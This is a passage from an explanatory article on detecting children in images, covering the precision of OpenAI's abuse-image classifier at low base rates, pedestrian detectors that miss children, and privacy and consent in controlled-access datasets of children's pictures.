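OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. It also explains that precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are abuse images, can be very different in practice from what it was in testing. This is because abuse images are so rare in practice. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 90% of abuse images and wrongly flag 1% of other pictures. About 99% of its flags would be correct in a test set where half the pictures are abuse images, but fewer than 1% would be correct on a website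 where 1 upload in 10,000 is an abuse image. Many of the false alarms could be ordinary family photographs, so a person has to review flagged pictures before anyone is reported.

All these results come from OpenAI's own tests. The two favourable accounts are not fully independent either, because ROOST worked with OpenAI on the release and Camille François, who co-wrote the article with Rodriguez, is at ROOST. But the most important number reflects badly on the product, which is a good reason to believe it. Other companies sell classifiers without publishing figures by race, so outsiders cannot tell whether theirs are better or worse. OpenAI has asked for shared, independent tests. Rebecca Portnoff, whose reports for Thorn covered what AI companies remove from their data, is leading research for ROOST on the accuracy of such tools.

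### Children on the road

A car that brakes for pedestrians also has to detect children, although it doesn't need to know that they are children. It could miss them more often than adults because they are smaller, and so take up less of the camera's picture, and because they may be less common in the training data.

The first reason is a matter of geometry. For a simple camera,

height in the picture = f × real height / distance

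where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With an f of 1,000, a child 1.1 metres tall who is standing 30 metres away is about 37 pixels high. An adult of 1.75 metres at the same distance is about 58 pixels high, and would have to be nearly 48 metres away to look as small as the child.

Researchers could therefore separate the two causes by comparing the detection rate for children at 30 metres with the rate for adults at 48, where both appear the same height in the picture. If the rates are equal, size explains the gap, and a sharper camera would help more than new training data. If the detector still misses more of the children, their scarcity in the training data, or their different proportions and movements, must account for the rest.

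Asano and colleagues' reassuring results don't show whether a detector can find children without being trained on pictures of them. Their fine-tuning pictures included people, and COCO labels both children and adults as "person", so the score might hardly change if a detector became worse at finding children but not adults. A carmaker would need pictures of children in its fine-tuning data and a separate test of how well its detector finds them.

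Children's privacy is easier to protect when training a pedestrian detector than when training an age estimator. A detector relies mostly on body shape, so a carmaker could hide children's faces and still keep their pictures in the training data, as the *R-LiViT* test on anonymised roadside pictures suggests. Blurring faces would remove most of the information an age estimator needs.

### Datasets with controlled access

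One compromise is to leave children out of a generator's training data but keep pictures of them in a separate dataset that only a few people can use. Access to abuse images usually has to be restricted because possessing them is a crime in most countries, but researchers have to decide how widely to share ordinary photographs.

Kireev and colleagues made their dataset fairly open. They published links to the pictures instead of copies, so a family that takes its photograph off the web also removes it from future downloads. They added digital fingerprints that let later users check whether a picture has changed. The drawback is that the dataset shrinks over time, so different researchers test on slightly different pictures.

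Distributing a dataset as links protects privacy only partly. LAION-5B is also a list of links, and Human Rights Watch still found identifiable Brazilian and Australian children in it. A list that labels the pictures of children is easier to misuse than an unlabelled one. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train a generator on these pictures, and that better child detectors could help people collect pictures of children as well as remove them. They consider the added risk marginal because larger collections are already public. This is a fair answer to the worry about abuse but a weaker answer to the privacy objection, because the existence of other collections doesn't make a child in this dataset any less exposed.

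NIST's tests use a more closed arrangement. Companies send in their programs, NIST runs them on photographs it keeps, and it publishes the error rates. The photographs are anonymised, and reviewers checked that the research protected the people in them. A similar body could hold pictures of children whose parents had agreed, and test training filters, age checks and abuse detectors on them without giving anyone a copy. Shi and colleagues plan something like this with their recordings of children's speech.

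Controlled access also creates a privacy risk, because it gathers sensitive pictures in a central store that someone could steal or use for another purpose. Checking that a detector works equally well for everyone adds to the risk, because somebody has to record each child's age, sex and ethnicity. Leaving out these labels would reveal less about each child, but OpenAI could discover the gap for Black children only because its test images had them.

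Consent is harder to handle for training than for testing, because deleting a photograph from a training set does not remove what a finished detector has learned from it. If a family withdraws a photograph from a test set, the next test runs without it. The children in abuse images had no say in the pictures being made, and many have never been identified, so nobody can ask them whether the images may be used. Some survivors might want their images used to find others, and some might not. The case for using the images anyway is that they already exist as evidence and that a good classifier reduces how often people see them, including investigators who would otherwise have to look through every file.

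Outsiders also can't inspect a closed dataset for mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform quite differently from OpenAI's. A shared test would reveal those differences, but its organisers would need lawful access to images from more than one country, and enough images of each group of children to give reliable rates.

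The finished detector also needs some protection, because it contains information learned from the closed dataset. OpenAI provides its classifier free of charge, but only to organisations that apply and can review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC.
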